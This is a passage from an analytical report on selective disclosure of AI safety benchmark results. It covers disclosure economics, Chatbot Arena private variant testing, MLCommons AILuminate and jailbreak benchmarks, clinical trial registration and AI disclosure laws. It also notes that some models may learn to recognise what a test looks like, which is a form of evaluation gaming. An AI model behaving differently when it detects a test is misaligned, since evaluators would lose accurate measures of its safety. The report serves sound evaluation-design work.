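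However, this argument holds only if every developer has a result and readers know that it does. Publishing must also be free, and the published result must be credible. Finally, readers must draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing.

### How innocent gaps stop the unraveling

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't change future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager knows anything, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no news. Managers who have results publish them only if they are above some threshold. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, worked out how that threshold moves.

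A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Let scores be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share $p$ of results be missing for innocent reasons unrelated to the score. Developers that have a result withhold it if it is below $t$. The gaps then come from two groups. The innocent ones make up a share $p$ of all results and would average 1/2. The withheld ones make up a share $(1-p)t$ and average $t/2$. The true average behind a gap is therefore

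$$v = \frac{p \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-p)\,t \times \tfrac{t}{2}}{p + (1-p)\,t} .$$

Suppose the index fills every gap with exactly this value. A developer whose score is right at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and withholding, so $v = t$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$(1-p)\,t^2 + 2p\,t - p = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{p}}{1+\sqrt{p}} .$$

When a quarter of results are innocently missing ($p = 0.25$), $\sqrt{p}$ is 0.5 and developers withhold every result below 1/3. The total share of missing results, innocent and withheld together, is $\sqrt{p}$.

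| Innocently missing | Developers withhold scores below | Withheld | Missing in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 16% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 49% | 0.41 | 21% | 70% |

A few innocent gaps provide cover for many others. When only 1% of results are innocently missing, nine out of ten gaps are deliberate.

The filled-in value is also wrong for almost every developer, though it is right on average. When $p$ is 25%, half of the missing scores are missing for innocent reasons and would average 0.50, while the other half are withheld and average about 0.17. Filling them all with 0.33 takes 17 points out of 100 from the average honest developer and gives 17 to the average developer that withholds a score. The builder can't make a better guess without being able to tell the two groups apart.

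This makes the reason codes more valuable. If evaluators could confirm 24 of every 25 innocent gaps, the builder could score those separately. Only about 1.3% of the remaining results would then be innocently missing, and the threshold would fall from 0.33 to about 0.10.

### What people do in experiments

Readers are also less skeptical than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to share it with a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

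The feedback condition is worrying for AI indices because readers of a ranking may never find out what a withheld result was. Players in a laboratory can learn over repeated rounds what kinds of results tend to be withheld.

*Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* describes another laboratory experiment, in which participants decided whether to report a test score as part of a college application. Participants with higher scores were more likely to report them. Participants were less likely to report when the school interpreted a missing score more favorably, an effect known in the paper as reverse unraveling. Those who weren't told how a school treated missing scores could partly learn it.

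### Test-optional college admissions

American colleges have run something close to this experiment with real applicants. When Covid-19 closed testing centers in 2020, most colleges stopped requiring test scores and generally told applicants that a missing score wouldn't count against them.

McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, studied 275,920 people who applied to 50 selective colleges for entry in fall 2021. All of them had an SAT score, which the researchers could see even when the colleges couldn't. Only 44% of the 503,247 applications included the score. Applicants disclosed high scores and withheld low ones, and many who applied to several colleges sent their score only to those where it was relatively high.

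Applicants also took account of what a college would guess if they withheld their scores. Among those with the same SAT score, applicants who had done better than their school grades would predict were more likely to disclose it. Disclosing results that beat the prediction is the best strategy when a scoring rule estimates missing results from other tests, and applicants seem to have found it even though they were applying to college for the first time.

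The pandemic also provided a rough test of Dye's idea. Where testing opportunities had fallen further, more applicants had an innocent reason for a missing score, and applicants with low scores were less likely to disclose them. This is the pattern the theory predicts, though those places may have differed in other ways.

Withholding scores usually matched the incentives. Among applicants in the lowest quarter of a college's score range, 56% of the colleges admitted those who withheld their scores at a rate at least three percentage points higher than those who disclosed them. In the top quarter, 58% of the colleges favored those who disclosed by at least the same margin. These comparisons don't adjust for the rest of the application, so they don't show that disclosure caused the differences.

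Selective reporting also inflated the published averages. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, compared applications to Dartmouth College before and after it stopped requiring test scores. Under the optional policy, 46% of applicants withheld their scores, and the average reported score rose from 1421 to 1465. If, as the researchers assume, the applicants were as strong as before, the withheld scores averaged about 1370. A college that substituted the reported average for the withheld scores would have overestimated them by almost 100 points.

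But some applicants withheld scores that would have helped them. Dartmouth judges scores in light of an applicant's background, so a 1450 from a student at a struggling school counts for more than the same score from a student at a rich one, but applicants couldn't see how it did this. Among less advantaged applicants with scores of at least 1420, the estimated chance of admission was 10.2% for those who reported their scores and 2.9% for those who didn't. The estimate relies on the minority of withheld scores that Dartmouth had on file, so the exact figures are uncertain.

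An AI index should publish how it treats missing results and enough context to interpret a score. Without that context, a developer that scores 60 on a very hard test might hide the result because 60 looks poor, even if every other model scored below 50.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose among versions of a model rather than tests. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. It measures preference rather than safety, but it shows what can happen when developers see a score before deciding whether to publish it.

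In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google among the anonymous competitors from January to March 2025. Meta's were all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

This raises the expected score even when every variant is equally good. A measured score is partly luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different one. If $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ equally good variants, then

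$$E\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > E\big[\hat\beta_k\big] \quad \text{for every } k ,$$

because the best of several is likely to be one that got lucky.

The researchers tried it on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of the researchers work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

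LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That's correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the better of two scores. The margins were about plus or minus 20 points. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

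The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely they spread the simulated scores, which seems a fair criticism. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in.

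New votes correct for luck in a model's score, but real differences between variants remain. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But a safety benchmark with fixed questions gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays in the table until someone reruns the test.

Even when a company submits the variant that really is best, the score is misleading if the company releases a different one. LMArena's leaderboard tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and Meta should have made that clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version. A developer could likewise submit an unusually cautious variant for safety testing and sell a more permissive one.

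The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few favored companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

Some of the rules have since changed. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated on April 30, applies a "preliminary" label to any model that was tested anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants. A company that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that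 the tested model is the one it will release. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

But developers can still test several private variants, see the results and withdraw the variants without publishing their scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules, also allows this. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public and permanent, including those of private variants. The new rules deal with luck and swapped models, but readers still can't see how many attempts a developer made.

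### How AI developers differ from these examples

An AI developer has many results to report or withhold, rather than one. Readers can sometimes learn from the pattern of reporting, but only if they follow several releases. For instance, they may notice that a company has stopped publishing a jailbreak score after doing so for each earlier model.

In practice, developers' reporting of AI safety results is far from complete, and Stanford HAI's table of safety benchmarks is 92% empty. In the one-test model with fully skeptical readers, the table would be that empty if about 85% of the results didn't exist. If readers are more trusting, as they were in the experiments, it could be that empty with far fewer nonexistent results. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of empty cells alone.

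Developers also have to pay for tests and can choose not to run them, whereas the disclosure models treat having information as a matter of luck. The scoring rule affects that choice. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted tests, and a developer's score on one of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under worst-case scoring, which counts a missing result as 0, running the test and publishing the result adds 5 points to the developer's total on average. If the index instead fills gaps with a test average of 50, the developer does best by running the test privately and publishing only a score above 50, which adds 1.25 points on average. The average gain from running the test is therefore four times as large under worst-case scoring, though this doesn't help a developer that can't afford the test.

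An index can accidentally discourage testing if it scores "never run" higher than "run but unpublished". A developer that expects a bad result then has a reason not to run the test, or not to admit running it. A missing test is excusable only if the developer had no practical way to run it.

Publishing can also have a downside. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing is as bad for a developer as losing $c$ points. A developer at the threshold $t$ does equally well by publishing, which gets it $t - c$, and by staying silent, which gets it $t/2$, so $t = 2c$. A downside worth 5 points therefore keeps every score below 10 hidden, even from perfectly skeptical readers.

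Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* finds that companies may disclose selectively when releasing information would itself reduce their future income. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a result that could help attackers, such as a detailed red-teaming report that shows which jailbreaks work. A developer could have a good reason to keep such a report private until it has fixed the problem.

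The security reason for withholding results is strongest when the results are bad, because a list of successful attacks is more useful to an attacker than a list of failed ones. So even a developer that is sincere about security will tend to withhold its worst results, and one that only wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same explanation. An index builder therefore can't assume that a gap coded as "withheld for security" is unrelated to the missing score. Publishing the percentage of attacks that succeeded, without the prompts, would remove most of the risk, although attackers could still use the percentages to find the model that is easiest to break.

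## Reporting rules that limit selective disclosure

Worst-case scoring removes the reason to hide a result, but it also gives low scores to developers whose results are missing for innocent reasons. An index can instead limit developers' choice of which results to report. The seven rules below do this and are listed in the order an index would apply them.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How developers get around it |
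|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the test list and weights in advance | Choosing tests after seeing the results | Developers can train for the tests | Training on similar questions |
| Register evaluations before running them | Burying a run after seeing its result | Paperwork and delay | Running the test privately first |
| Have the index or a third party run the tests | Repeating a test and reporting the best run | Money, and access to every model | Refusing access |
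| Require results for the exact released version | Testing a safer model than the one on sale | New tests after each update | Changing the model after the test |
| Require all results in a dimension, or none | Dropping the worst test | One failed run can void several good ones | Leaving out the whole dimension |
| Publish refusals and their reasons | Passing off a refusal as an innocent gap | Disputes about the reason | Citing security |
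| Audit for unpublished runs | Leaving runs out of the register | An auditor with access to company records | Keeping no records |

### Announcing the tests but not the questions

An index that publishes its list of tests beforehand will show an empty cell when a developer skips a jailbreak test, whereas one that collects whatever safety results it can find will not. Publishing the list first also stops the index's own staff from dropping a test after seeing who did badly on it. The Future of Life Institute achieves some of this by changing its list slowly. Of the 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 edition, 35 came from the previous one, so companies could predict most of them.

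The drawback is that developers can train for a test they know is coming. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming, and that when models are trained on much of the internet, their training data may already include questions meant to be new to them. Some of this training is welcome, as when a developer learns that jailbreaks count for a fifth of the score and makes its model harder to jailbreak, which is what the index is meant to encourage. It becomes a problem when the model learns particular questions.

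MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, tries to allow the first kind of preparation without the second. AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, covers 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the categories, the standard for judging responses and 12,000 practice prompts per language are public. The official test uses a different 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps both these and the model that scores the responses hidden. Developers get their grades but never see which official prompts their system failed.

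MLCommons balanced the two sets of prompts so that a system should score about the same on both, and an index could use that balance to catch developers who trained on the practice set. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0016 ,$$

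or 0.16 percentage points. A difference of a full point is therefore much too large to be chance, provided the same judge scored both sets.

Hidden prompts tend to leak, though. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can end up in later training data. Replacing part of the hidden set in each round limits the effect of leaks. An index's operators can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before testing, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When they later retire and release the questions, outsiders can use the hash to check that nobody swapped them.

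A model can also learn to recognize what a test looks like. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 dangerous requests, first as written and then reworded with known jailbreak techniques. Three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe responses less often when the requests were reworded. They may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, but they may also have failed to understand the reworded requests, or the judge may have misclassified their responses. Adding harmless requests in jailbreak form would help distinguish these explanations.

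### Who runs the tests

When an outsider runs every test, a developer can't run one repeatedly and report only the best result. HELM, the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, and MLCommons's AILuminate all work this way. MLCommons only needs to send prompts and receive responses, so developers don't have to hand over any code. It also has a policy defining which systems it will include, and it gives developers notice and a practice test first.

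Developers can still refuse to have their systems tested or their results published. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems that qualified for AILuminate but have no grade: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Nemotron version of Llama 3.3. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A provider that prohibits testing may not know how its system would do, while one that asks for an omission may have seen a bad result. The list doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so an index that uses it can only record "no access, or run but unpublished".

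Providers named for refusing can also get more unwelcome publicity than providers whose systems were tested. On its page of Chinese practice results, MLCommons names the same three systems but lists the tested ones, including any graded "Fair", under labels such as "SUT 9" (system under test), because it doesn't name tested systems while a benchmark is in development.

An index's operators have different options after a refusal, depending on how the developer has released the model. If anyone can download it, they can test it without the developer's help unless the license forbids benchmarking. All eight models in the jailbreak benchmark were downloadable, and none had such a license. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, the operators can buy access, subject to the terms of use. If the model is available only inside the company, they can only record their request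 and the refusal, and withhold a rank if the missing dimension is compulsory.

Testing only downloadable models would avoid most refusals but leave out many of the models people use most. A regulator can instead demand access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has had this power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

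An outside evaluator isn't necessarily independent. The jailbreak benchmark's contributors include an employee of Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemma 4 is one of the models they tested. MLCommons responds to such concerns by citing its open process and the several outside suppliers who write its prompts.

Evaluators' mistakes can affect every model in the table. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report at least 37.9% of any model's responses as unsafe, and the overall figure under attack was 18.65%. The responses that people labeled were probably harder to judge than most. An evaluator should therefore publish its error rates, as MLCommons did, and measure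 them on a sample that resembles the real test.

### Testing the version on sale

Under AILuminate's rules, any change that affects how a system turns a prompt into a response makes it a different system, including a change to its standing instructions or randomness setting. This prevents a developer from earning a grade with one version and selling another, but developers update chatbots so often that many grades would soon be out of date.

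MLPerf, a family of MLCommons benchmarks that measure how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models, is more flexible. MLCommons lets companies submit "preview" systems that aren't yet on sale. A company must then resubmit the system as an available product in the next round, or in the first round after 140 days if that is later, and the product must perform at least as well as the preview. Otherwise MLCommons marks the preview result invalid.

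A safety index could adopt most of this by labeling a pre-release result "preliminary" and removing it after a deadline unless someone had tested the public version. The public version would not need to score as well or better, since the index could replace the old score with the new one. A developer might still make the model more permissive the day after the test, or send test traffic to a more cautious version. Unannounced checks from ordinary customer accounts would catch some of this.

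Some evaluations do need a different version of the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the access that companies promise outside evaluators when they sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That access can include the versions with the fewest safeguards, which reveal what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Results from those versions belong in a separate column, because in the main ranking they would make a developer that shared such a version look more dangerous than one that hadn't.

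### All the results in a dimension, or none

A developer that wants an official AILuminate grade must run the tests for all 12 hazard categories. MLPerf lets companies choose which tests to run. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) reported that Nvidia was the only company to have run every test in every round of the "closed" division, which has the stricter comparison rules.

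MLPerf also lets companies see their rivals' results and then withdraw any of their own that look bad by comparison. In a 2024 copy of the rules, participants receive a summary of everyone's results on submission day and have 19 days to withdraw some or all of their own. The public sees no results until publication, and MLCommons later deletes the private files. Withdrawal has a legitimate use, because participants review one another's work during those weeks and find errors. A safety index could allow withdrawals only for confirmed errors and print "withdrawn" in the cell.

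If a model scores 90, 85, 80 and 25 on the four honesty tests in a dimension, a developer that publishes only the best three can report an average of 85. Under an all-or-none rule, the developer must either report the full average of 70 or leave the dimension blank. If the index renormalizes and the model averages more than 70 elsewhere, the developer will leave it blank, so the rule works best where the dimension is compulsory. The rule also needs an exception for technical failures that the evaluator confirms, or one crashed run would erase three valid results.

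A developer could also advertise a good result from a practice run. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit this by banning the publication of any unofficial AILuminate result. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* instead let companies publish results that MLCommons hasn't reviewed if they label them as unverified. A label seems better for safety results, because a ban can also keep outside researchers from publishing alarming results from the practice test.

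The AILuminate guidelines allow an index to combine several AILuminate tests if the publisher cites each official score and explains how it combined them. They also forbid comparing AILuminate results with results from other benchmarks. It isn't clear whether an index may average an AILuminate score with, say, a MASK score, so a builder should ask MLCommons first.

### Refusals and good reasons for secrecy

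An index that publishes refusals has to decide which reasons for refusing it will accept. The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark is a useful comparison because its makers withheld a lot and explained why. They published each model's overall grade and how much its safety fell under attack, but gave results by hazard only for all eight models combined. They also withheld the attack prompts and the code.

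Maple and colleagues give three main reasons for not publishing detailed results. The results could help attackers, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Developers could train against known prompts, which would raise scores without making models safer. The results for each hazard also weren't accurate enough to publish for individual models.

The last reason explains the missing hazard results in this release, and the sample sizes support it. Each hazard had only 24 original prompts. If a model gave unsafe responses to 20% of them, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone would be about 16 percentage points either way. Even the combined figures can rest on very few responses. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes before any attack was three responses out of 192.

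Withholding each model's results also deprives people of useful information. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organizations that deal with it, and MLCommons expects to publish them once it can give proper error margins. For violent crimes, the combined unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, but buyers can't see which models were responsible.

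MLCommons withheld the same details for all eight models, so no developer could improve its rank by withholding a bad result. Index publishers can ask developers who cite security as a reason for withholding details to meet a similar standard by publishing the attack success rate with a margin of error and giving the prompts and responses to an independent reviewer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly says that evaluators may withhold sensitive details but should report the configuration they tested and the uncertainty in the results.

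### Registering and auditing a developer's own tests

Outsiders can't run some tests of dangerous capabilities because the tests need secret material or months of work inside the company, so an index may have to rely on the developer's results. Medicine has long had the same problem with drug companies.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared published studies with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, three were published as negative results, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published.

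Clinical trial registration is meant to prevent selective disclosure. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public register and state which outcomes they will measure. Major medical journals have required registration since 2005, and a 2007 US law requires many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion.

Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that only 41% of the 4,209 trials due to report had done so on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time the FDA had never imposed one.

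Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) followed 67 trials in five leading journals. In their published papers, the trial researchers left out 354 outcomes they had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so.

Still, registration may have changed what gets reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, when registration began, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. The treatments and other things also changed over the same period, so we can't attribute the whole drop to registration. Even partial compliance is useful, since anyone can list the trials whose results are overdue.

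AI evaluations would be easier to hide than clinical trials, which need patients, hospitals and ethical approval. A developer can run a benchmark overnight and register it the next morning if the result is good. The best remedy is to require developers to register an evaluation before they receive the questions. The developer would register the model version, settings, number of attempts and publication date, and the evaluator would then send prompts that nobody had used before. MLPerf does something similar when it releases the random seeds for some of its tests a week before the deadline.

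Only an audit can find unregistered runs of tests that don't need new questions. An auditor could compare the register with computing logs and outside evaluators' contracts, and interview staff. MLPerf's system of having competitors inspect each other's code wouldn't be enough. Competitors are motivated to find problems, but they see only what a company submitted.

An audit also needs a penalty. Suppose hiding a result gains a developer $g$ points, and the chance of getting caught is $q$. Hiding doesn't pay if the penalty $P$ satisfies

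$$P \ge \frac{1-q}{q}\,g .$$

If hiding a result raises a developer's score by 5 points and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the penalty must be worth at least 45 points to deter this. Deducting 45 points would make the score meaningless, so removing the developer from the ranking for one edition is more sensible.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that regulators will presume that providers who follow the code comply with the Act. The code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), will often require signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art, but it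 doesn't give them all one list of tests. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

California's SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. However, each developer conducts these assessments under its own framework, so two companies could test for different things and both comply.

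The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires less public disclosure about risks from models that a company uses internally. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments removed them from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The ban on false or misleading statements also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

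New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A framework describes what a company plans to do about risks, so publishing one doesn't reveal how its model scored. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits might uncover unpublished runs if auditors have to look for them, but they wouldn't put every company through the same tests.

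None of the four rules requires a full, comparable set of results. They also focus on catastrophic or systemic risks, so a company could comply with all of them and publish nothing on calibration or everyday honesty. Index builders can still use the disclosures to improve their reason codes. If a California transparency report mentions an outside evaluator whose results aren't public, the builder can change the code from "never run" to "run but unpublished".

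### A model rule set

An index could adopt the following rules, adjusting the numbers to its size and budget:

1. The index publishes its dimensions, tests, weights and scoring method six months before testing, and keeps the questions hidden.
2. The index or an approved evaluator runs the tests. A developer's own result counts only if the developer registered the test beforehand.
3. Results from a pre-release version are preliminary, don't count toward a rank, and expire after 90 days.
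4. A dimension counts only if the model has results for all its tests, except for failures that the evaluator confirms.
5. The index prints every refusal and withdrawal with its date and reason.
6. A model needs results for misuse resistance and agent security, and coverage of at least 80%, to get a rank.
7. An auditor checks a random sample of developers each year. A developer that hid a run loses its rank for one edition.

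Suppose an invented developer, Larkspur, reports four of six equally weighted dimensions, with scores of 88, 84, 80 and 92. An index that renormalized would give it 86. The rules lead to a different result:

| Dimension | What Larkspur reports | What the index does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse resistance | 88, from the index's own test | Counts it |
| Honesty | 84, the average of three registered tests; it registered a fourth but didn't publish it | Doesn't count it until the fourth result is public |
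| Calibration | 80, from an approved evaluator | Counts it |
| Privacy | 92, from a pre-release version | Marks it preliminary and schedules a new test |
| Agent security | Nothing; its terms of use forbid testing | Prints "no access" and the date of the refusal |
| Conduct in long tasks | Nothing; the evaluator's run crashed | Repeats the test |

Only two dimensions count, so coverage is 33% and Larkspur has no rank. Larkspur then publishes the fourth honesty result, a 40, which lowers that dimension to 73. The released version scores 90 for privacy, and the repeated test of long tasks gives 75. Coverage is now 83%, and the full score must lie between 67.7 and 84.3. Larkspur still has no rank because agent security, the missing dimension, is compulsory.

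If Larkspur then allows the agent security test and scores 45 on it, its overall score falls from 86 to 75.2. A rival with complete results and a score of 80 would then rank above Larkspur instead of below it.
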